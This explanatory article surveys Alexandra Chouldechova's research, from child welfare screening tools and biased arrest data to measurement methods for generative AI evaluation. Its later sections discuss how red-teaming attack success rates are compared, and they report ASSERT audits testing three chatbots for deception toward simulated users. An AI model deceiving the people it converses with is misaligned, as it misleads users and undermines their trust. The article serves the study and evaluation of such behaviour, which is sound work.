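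That spring, another Carnegie Mellon group, which did not include Chouldechova, published *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Its main finding, given in the title, supports the county's emphasis on human judgment but does little to defend the scores. If workers have to reduce the disparities, the process is fairer than the tool alone would be.

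In January 2023, the AP reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinizing the tool over possible discrimination against disabled parents, after several civil rights complaints the previous fall (Fortune, 2023). One couple, the Hackneys, lost custody of their eight-month-old daughter after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. According to Youth Today, they and their lawyer believed that the tool might have flagged them because of their disabilities. They could not check this because families cannot see their scores.

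Outside analysts also examined the tool. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union, treats the tool's design choices as policy decisions. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes social workers using the scores in decisions about custody. The county has said that it uses the score only to screen calls, which matches the 2018 case study. But a score that prompts an investigation can still lead to a child's removal, even if nobody looks at the score again.

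Much of the dispute depends on whether removals accurately measure children's risk. The 2018 figures suggest that, at the highest score, the tool did not overstate black children's risk relative to white children's and, if anything, understated it. But that comparison uses the county's removals to measure risk. If officials and courts remove black children too readily, a model can predict removals accurately and still reproduce that bias.

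Allegheny County still uses the tool and has advised other jurisdictions, according to its current page. Allegheny County (2024) listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the places using similar tools.

### How past decisions distort the data

If an investigation leads to help and the help works, the records show a family that had no further trouble. A model trained on those records may rate similar families as low-risk and not in need of investigation. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler, Edward Kennedy and Chouldechova argued that a screener needs to know what would happen *without* an investigation, while the usual model predicts outcomes under past decisions.

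Take two kinds of report, A and B, with 100 of each:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another report without an investigation | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of another report after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Number investigated | 80 | 10 |
| Further reports after an investigation | 8 | 1 |
| Further reports without one | 12 | 27 |
| Total further reports | 20 | 28 |

The usual model would estimate a risk of 20% for A and 28% for B, and so rank B as more urgent. But without an investigation, A is twice as risky as B. Screeners who followed this model would stop investigating the families who benefited most from investigation.

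A counterfactual model learns from the cases that nobody investigated, which gives the right answers here, 60% and 30%. Testing such a model is harder, because investigated cases never reveal what would have happened otherwise. Coston and colleagues adapted a method called doubly robust estimation. To estimate the average risk without an investigation, it calculates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right].$$

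Here $X_i$ is the information about case $i$, and $\hat{s}_0(X_i)$ is its predicted risk without an investigation. $T_i$ is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if not, $\hat{\pi}(X_i)$ is the estimated chance that it would investigate, and $Y_i$ is 1 if another report followed.

The method starts with the predictions and corrects them using the errors in cases that nobody investigated. Suppose a model wrongly predicts 50% for every A report. Among the 20 that nobody investigated, the true rate is 60%, so the average error is 10 percentage points. These 20 are one-fifth of the A reports, so each counts five times and together they represent all 100. Adding the average error raises the estimate from 50% to the correct 60%. In large samples, the method works if either the risk model or the model of past decisions is right.

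The researchers tested the approach on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. If screeners investigated the half of reports that the usual model rated riskier, they would miss nearly 50% of the cases in which the county had removed a child. With the counterfactual model, they would miss 27%.

The approach assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the family's risk. Coston and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can test this assumption. It is more plausible here than in many settings because the data included the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings, but a screener may still respond to something in a call that the data don't include. Because removals are observed only after an investigation, the study also had to predict further reports, the outcome the county had rejected as a guide to screening.

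Fairness measures have the same problem. Suppose a school tutors only boys, and everyone it tutors passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail *without* tutoring will seem to have a higher false positive rate for boys, since some of the boys it flagged went on to pass. Coston and colleagues proved that equality on the usual fairness measures implies equality on the counterfactual ones only under conditions unlikely to hold. They also showed that a standard method of correcting unfairness can widen the counterfactual gap.

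### Arrests as a record of crime

Criminal justice tools have a different problem, because they predict arrests while courts care about crimes. Many researchers thought that arrests for violent crimes were a reasonably unbiased substitute. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested that view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white.

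Within states, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mainly because arrests were less common where a larger share of offenders were black. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that police may devote fewer resources to less serious violence against black victims, or that black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with investigations.

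The evidence suggests that arrest data exaggerate black people's relative risk for drug and traffic offenses but could understate it for robbery and assault. Arrest rates also varied greatly by type of crime, so a tool could severely underestimate the risk that sex offenders will reoffend.

There is no simple correction, because when the researchers used regression to isolate the effect of race, its size and even its direction depended on which crimes they included. The data also omit crimes that nobody reported to the police.

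### Students and public roles

Chouldechova and Kennedy advised Amanda Coston's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon from 2017 to 2023. Coston then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England and became an assistant professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Lingwei Cheng were also junior collaborators in this work.

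Chouldechova served on Pittsburgh's task force on public algorithms and was a fellow at the Partnership on AI. She also sat on the Pretrial Research Advisory Board of the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, according to Microsoft Research. She co-chaired the program committee of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) and served on its executive committee. The Allegheny case study appeared at the first FAccT conference, in 2018, and the papers by Coston and Stapleton appeared at later ones.

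## What changed when she moved to Microsoft Research?

At Carnegie Mellon, Chouldechova mostly studied tools that score people or cases. At Microsoft Research she has worked mainly on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and on how to measure what it does. An evaluator can compare a risk score with what later happened, even if arrests are a biased record of it. Measuring whether a chatbot stereotypes people can be harder, because no such record exists and people disagree about what would count as stereotyping.

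She was a Principal Researcher at Microsoft while on leave from Carnegie Mellon University, where she was the Estella Loomis McCandless Associate Professor of Statistics and Public Policy. Her Carnegie Mellon post ended in 2024. Microsoft Research's FATE staff page listed her as a Senior Principal Researcher in December 2025. The page no longer listed her in February 2026, but a paper from May 2026 gives Microsoft Research as her affiliation.

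She was working with Hanna Wallach, now a vice president and distinguished scientist at Microsoft, by 2019. That year they published *Bias in Bios* with Maria De-Arteaga and others. *Bias in Bios* examines gender bias in systems that predict people's occupations from online biographies. According to Microsoft Research, a second 2019 paper by largely the same team won a best paper award at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

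### Estimates for small groups

Chouldechova continued to work on fairness between groups. She and Miroslav Dudík, another FATE researcher, studied *disaggregated evaluation*, which means measuring a system's performance separately for each group of people. The obvious method is to split the data by group and calculate a rate for each, but the samples quickly become tiny.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to refer high-risk diabetes patients to extra care. The sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80. Only six of those 620 were Hispanic. If the model refers 20% of a group, an estimate of that rate based on 620 patients will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and one based on six patients by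 about 16. Evaluators often leave such small groups out or merge them into a category called "other."

The researchers' solution was to borrow information from related groups. Let $Z_a$ be the rate measured in group $a$, and let $\phi^a$ list the group's features, such as its age band, sex and race, and its patients' average number of earlier hospital visits. The method predicts each group's rate as $\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a$, choosing $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ to minimize

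$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|_1 .$$

Here $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the measured rate. Smaller groups have larger variances, so they count for less. The last term is the lasso penalty, which Chouldechova had extended at Stanford to handle curved effects. Because the features also include a separate indicator for every group, the method returns each group's own measured rate when $\lambda$ is zero. When $\lambda$ is very large, it gives every group the same rate. For values in between, the estimate for the six Hispanic women depends partly on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

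But if those six women really are unlike everyone else, the method will pull their estimate away from the truth. Herlihy and colleagues accepted some of this bias in exchange for a larger reduction in random error. They tested this by drawing samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions, for which they knew the correct answers. Their method was much more accurate than the standard one, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that also pull estimates toward an average did about as well overall, but the new method tended to be best for small groups. It also produced confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and about as reliable.

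The regression can also help explain a gap. If speech recognition works badly for Black women, for example, an analyst can test whether the separate gaps for Black people and for women account for it or whether there is an additional problem. In the diabetes data, the researchers found no detectable differences in false negative rates, but they concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the model treated every group equally. *SureMap* (2024), which Dudík and Chouldechova also worked on, addresses the same estimation problem, including cases with several related tasks.

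### From a broad concept to a number

Better estimates do not help if evaluators haven't decided what they are estimating. Wallach and Chouldechova each led a paper on that problem in late 2024 and contributed to the other's. Both papers adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring concepts such as democracy.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues described four levels in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024). Their longer version for the machine learning conference ICML 2025 uses the example of text that demeans social groups. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by that. *Systematization* narrows it to an explicit definition, which names the groups covered and the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The *measurement instrument*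 puts the definition into practice, for instance through written guidelines and trained annotators. Applying the instrument to a system's outputs gives the *measurements*.

In that version, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that machine learning researchers often skip from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping define the concept only loosely and rely on crowdworkers, who may disagree about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. Studies of whether a model repeats its training data have a similar problem, since someone must decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or 50 are needed.

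In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) proposed that every evaluation should fit one template: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Each of the four parts, not just the concept, has to go from a vague idea to an explicit definition to a practical procedure. Their example was a conversational search engine that may stereotype people.

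| Part | In the example | A choice that changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Stereotyping | Whether true generalizations count |
| Instances | The system's responses | Whether annotators also see the user's query |
| Population | Typical use | Whether the sample comes from ordinary users or from testers trying to provoke bad answers |
| Amount | Prevalence | Whether to count responses or the users who receive them |

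An evaluation might find stereotypes in 1% of ordinary responses and 30% of responses to hostile testers. Both figures can be correct, but only the first measures typical use. The precisely defined amount to be measured is the estimand, which the paper calls the target parameter. Once evaluators define it, they can use ordinary statistical methods to correct for an unrepresentative sample or calculate the uncertainty. Chouldechova had met the same issue in her early work on search engines, where a stranger's rating precisely measured something slightly different from what was intended.

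Wallach and colleagues also listed ways to check *validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to capture. For example, a measure of demeaning text should not merely track hostile text. They counted the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. If a company used the demeaning-text measure to suppress such text, it might also block help for people writing about their own experience of abuse.

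### What a definition costs and who writes it

The ICML paper answers several objections its authors had heard from colleagues. One was that researchers lack the time, money or desire to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues replied that the framework doesn't require it, though they recommended it for high-stakes uses. Another was that getting the field to adopt the framework would take a lot of work. They agreed, but said any other way of fixing evaluation would also take a lot of work.

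Chouldechova and her colleagues then tested whether AI could reduce the work of writing these definitions (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*). They had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy in two ways. The direct method used one prompt to request the whole definition. The multi-agent method had some copies of the model review the literature, others play a panel of experts, and others draft and criticize the definition. The researchers also put definitions from published papers into the same format for comparison. An expert then scored each definition from 1 to 5.

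| | Multi-agent | Direct | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate-based rhetoric** | | | |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of putting into practice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Digital empathy** | | | |
| Clarity | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ease of putting into practice | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The AI definitions mostly scored higher than the reference ones, but the published papers were not written for this format. The scores were also low in absolute terms, especially for clarity. One AI definition defined "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The multi-agent method's main advantage was that it recorded how it reached its definition, although its sources were harder to trace than those of the published papers.

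This evidence is thin because each concept had only one expert, and both experts were coauthors, though they had not helped produce the definitions. The study did not test whether the definitions led to better measurements. The process would still take experts' time, since each spent about 15 hours on the evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues presented the AI drafts as a starting point, arguing that people usually skip this step entirely.

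Reducing the work of writing a definition does not settle who should decide what it says. Wallach and colleagues argued that a written definition lets users, policymakers and members of affected groups take part, because they can dispute it without understanding the software. They also acknowledged that choosing some groups to protect gives others lower priority, and warned that people may feel excluded if researchers consult them only after writing the definition. Agarwal and colleagues added that simulated experts cannot replace real ones or affected communities.

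Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) went further in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, an article that is not about Chouldechova's work. They wanted audits to examine who sets a system's goals and who can contest the results. Their example was an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of care, not the need for it, and less money had historically been spent on Black patients who were equally ill. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

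Chouldechova and colleagues cited the same health care study when they described the limits of their framework, which does not help anyone choose what to measure or decide what to do with the result. A written definition gives outsiders something specific to object to, but companies can ignore the objections. In 2026 Chouldechova coauthored a paper with Tonya Nguyen and others on involving stakeholders in checking and refining such measurements.

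### When can two attack success rates be compared?

*Red teaming* means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Testers often report an *attack success rate*, and developers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined when such comparisons are meaningful. Chouldechova and A. Feder Cooper contributed equally.

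They set two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they called conceptual coherence, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The first condition fails surprisingly often. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success. If a tester makes 50 independent attempts and counts the request as a success when any of them works, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64 .$$

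Reports of 64% and 2% could therefore describe the same system. The researchers said that comparing such figures is like judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. They found a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. With 392 attempts, a method that succeeds 1% of the time on each attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

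Knowing the number of attempts is not enough to convert between the average success rate per attempt and the success rate after repeated attempts. If every request has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, about 64% of requests will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average per attempt is still 2%, but only 2% of requests will succeed in 50 attempts. In their experiments, the researchers found that settings with almost the same average success per attempt could have very different success rates after repeated attempts.

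A test can be invalid because its requests are poorly chosen. In one set of ten requests, answering any of them was supposed to break a company's rules on political activity. The researchers judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A system that answers the harmless ones will wrongly look unsafe.

It can also fail because of the *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

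$$(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha),$$

where FNR and FPR are the judge's false negative and false positive rates. In an example from the paper, two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's false negative rate | 24% | 10% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
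| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on it. As with COMPAS, similar overall accuracy can hide unequal error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommended that testers report the judge's performance separately for each system and correct for large differences. They exempted red teaming meant only to find examples of bad behavior, since one example is enough to show a problem exists.

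### Checking an AI judge when people disagree

The judge is now often a *large language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. To check one, evaluators usually ask several people to rate each item, combine their ratings into a single "gold label," and count how often the model's rating matches it. This assumes that each item has one correct rating. Luke Guerdan of Carnegie Mellon, who did part of the work as a Microsoft intern, led a study with Chouldechova and others of what happens when items don't have one correct rating. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two causes of this problem: an instruction may lack context, or a concept such as "stereotype" may be poorly defined.

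In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) traced much of the trouble to forcing raters to pick one answer. Suppose ten people all think a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. When they have to choose, nine pick "not toxic," which becomes the gold label. One AI judge also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Another rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. The usual check favors the second judge, although the first judge's assessment matches the raters'.

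The remedy is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it. Evaluators can then compare the judge with the range of human opinion. They still have to decide how many people must find a comment toxic before it counts as toxic, which Guerdan and colleagues called a policy decision.

In this first version of the study, they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that the usual check selected performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. They named the problem "rating indeterminacy" in the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

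### ASSERT

Microsoft researchers have since built the framework into software. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool organized around the parts that *A Shared Standard* requires. Following Agarwal and colleagues, the tool uses a language model to draft the definition, which researchers then edit. It generates test conversations, has an AI judge score them, and keeps a written record of every choice. Riccardo Fogliato, the corresponding author, had worked with Chouldechova at Carnegie Mellon. The paper thanks her, but she is not an author.

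Fogliato and colleagues used ASSERT to test three models for deception in conversation: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3. Each model had 120 conversations with a simulated user and also served as a judge. The table shows the share of conversations that the judge considered free of violations.

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
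| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Changing the judge moved GPT-5.5's compliance rate from 80% to 95% on the same conversations. It also changed the ranking: GPT-5.5 came first when it was the judge, and Opus 4.7 came first under the other two judges. Random variation cannot easily explain this, since repeating the GPT-5.5 judge's scoring five times gave rates between 81% and 83%. Two of the judges gave similar overall rates, 82% and 80%, but disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations.

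Other choices in the test's design also affected the results. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 82% to more than 90% when a different model played the user, and again when the judge required stronger evidence of a violation. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that a release decision should probably not rest on a gap between two systems if reasonable changes to the test could produce one of the same size.

The number of rules in the definition also affects the results, because breaking any one of them makes a conversation noncompliant. If a judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently, it will fail 2% of faultless conversations under a definition with one rule and about 18% under a definition with ten. Someone could therefore make a system look worse just by splitting the rules more finely. ASSERT records such choices but doesn't determine which are right, and Fogliato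 and colleagues acknowledged that editing a definition only moves the choices into the edited text.
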